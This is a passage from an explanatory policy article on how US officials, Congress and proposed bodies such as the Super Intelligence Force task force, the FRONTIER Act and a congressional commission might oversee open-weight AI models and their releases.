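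Officials can also restrict exports of a closed model, as the June letter did. The Biden administration's broader rule on exporting model weights exempted weights that were already public, and the Trump administration isn't enforcing it. The Commerce Department could try to require a licence before an American company publishes weights, since publication makes them available in every country. However, American export rules have long excluded most published information, and the department would probably have to defend the change in court against free-speech challenges. None of these measures would withdraw weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's.

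### The task force, the science advisers and the testing centre

Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. The task force's other leaders are also officials, so it is not an advisory council, though Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

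The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it has 120 days from that date to report to the President, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027. The reported subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

Those subjects do not explicitly include open weights, but Clayton told CNBC the day after the first meeting that open-source models, once released, can serve good or "nefarious" purposes (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Vinh Nguyen, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, included open-weight security among his priorities for the task force (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

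The task force's main project suits closed models better than open ones. The task force is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards, and is considering whether to make these reports mandatory. OpenAI can report attacks it sees on its own service, but Larkfield could report only what others tell it.

Clayton has also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Responsibility is clear enough when Anthropic runs the agent itself, but much less clear when a stranger has removed an open-weight model's refusals and given it new tools. SB 1047's drafters repeatedly revised their answer to this question, and the task force would need someone who knows how altered models spread.

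That advice could come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the nearest thing to an outside council in this arrangement. The task force asked it for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Open weights are relevant to all three. Clayton said the study would draw on experts including Nobel laureates. David Sacks, who leads the council, was previously the administration's AI czar, so he recently helped make the policy on which the council is advising.

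The government's own testing centre, CAISI, has the most experience with open-weight models, but it is struggling. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published the assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July and had earlier judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and by 8 November it had not resumed.

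The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April it hired a director, who left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

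For an open-weight model, the centre's silence matters more than whom it reports to. Hospitals that might face attackers using the next Kimi model, and the people who advise those hospitals, need to know what it can do. If the centre is still testing such models, officials get the results but the public can't read them, so they fail the simplest of the five tests for a council.

### The bills and the commission

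Members of Congress have proposed more formal arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later "substantial modification". This definition is simpler than Saxena's account suggests and avoids a circular test, but, like SB 1047's threshold, it misses dangerous models that are cheap to train.

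The bill defines large developers by computing power, regardless of whether their weights are public. The definition also includes developers operating in foreign commerce, which might formally cover Moonshot, though American officials would have trouble enforcing the requirements in Beijing. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect their weights from theft. This requirement, like the similar one in the EU, is a poor fit for open-weight developers.

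Counting modifications raises another problem for open models. If a small company fine-tunes a model that is already over the threshold, the new total is over it too, so the company could become a frontier developer unless its changes don't count as "substantial". According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the under secretary would write the rules on modifications. A council of people who adapt open models could be very useful here.

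The bill would use outside experts as auditors, requiring the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that this duty would apply only to a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. If Larkfield had $1 billion in revenue, it could publish a very powerful model without that check. The government could impose emergency restrictions where a catastrophic risk is imminent, but imminence may be hard to show for an open-weight release, since the harm might come a year later.

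A Senate draft would give the government a stronger power, letting officials block the release of models they judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays this from a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The draft's text was not public when she wrote in September. If officials used this power before 1 June, Larkfield's weights would stay on its own computers while a judge heard the case.

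Reuters reported that the draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models. If "most advanced" means the best models at the time, an open-weight model that reaches the same dangerous skill six months later might never qualify. Defining the term by a fixed level of capability would avoid this. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. No role for an outside council has been reported.

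Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, instead proposes a bipartisan commission in Baird (2026), *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. It would include members from Congress, AI companies and public interest groups, as well as independent experts, and would deliver its first report after six months. The commission would consider the government's role, developers' responsibilities, information sharing and alliances abroad. Baird does not list open weights as a separate question, but the commission could hardly decide what developers are responsible for without considering them.

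| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan is reworking it | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | A proposal in an opinion article |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities | For the commission to recommend |
| Power over a release | Emergency restrictions | Officials could block it, subject to a court challenge | None |
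| Outside advice | Licensed auditors for the largest developers | No settled role | The commission itself |

Baird's proposed commission would provide the most outside advice, but it would offer the least protection until it reported. If Congress created it in January 2027, its first report would arrive in July. By then, open-weight models could have matched the closed models available in January. Baird partly addresses this delay by asking Congress to require government safety reviews immediately. The commission would also be temporary, so someone else would have to judge models released after it disbanded.

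Politics may change all three. John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the Senate draft's three negotiators, will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chairman when the new Congress begins in January. The FRONTIER Act will lapse then if it hasn't passed. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a version that overrides only weaker state laws and adds audits of AI systems that help build new models.

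Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and largely run under government supervision. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. The companies best able to fund the regulator sell closed models, and they could end up judging their cheapest competitors unless its rules reserved seats for open-weight developers and for people with no stake in either kind of model.
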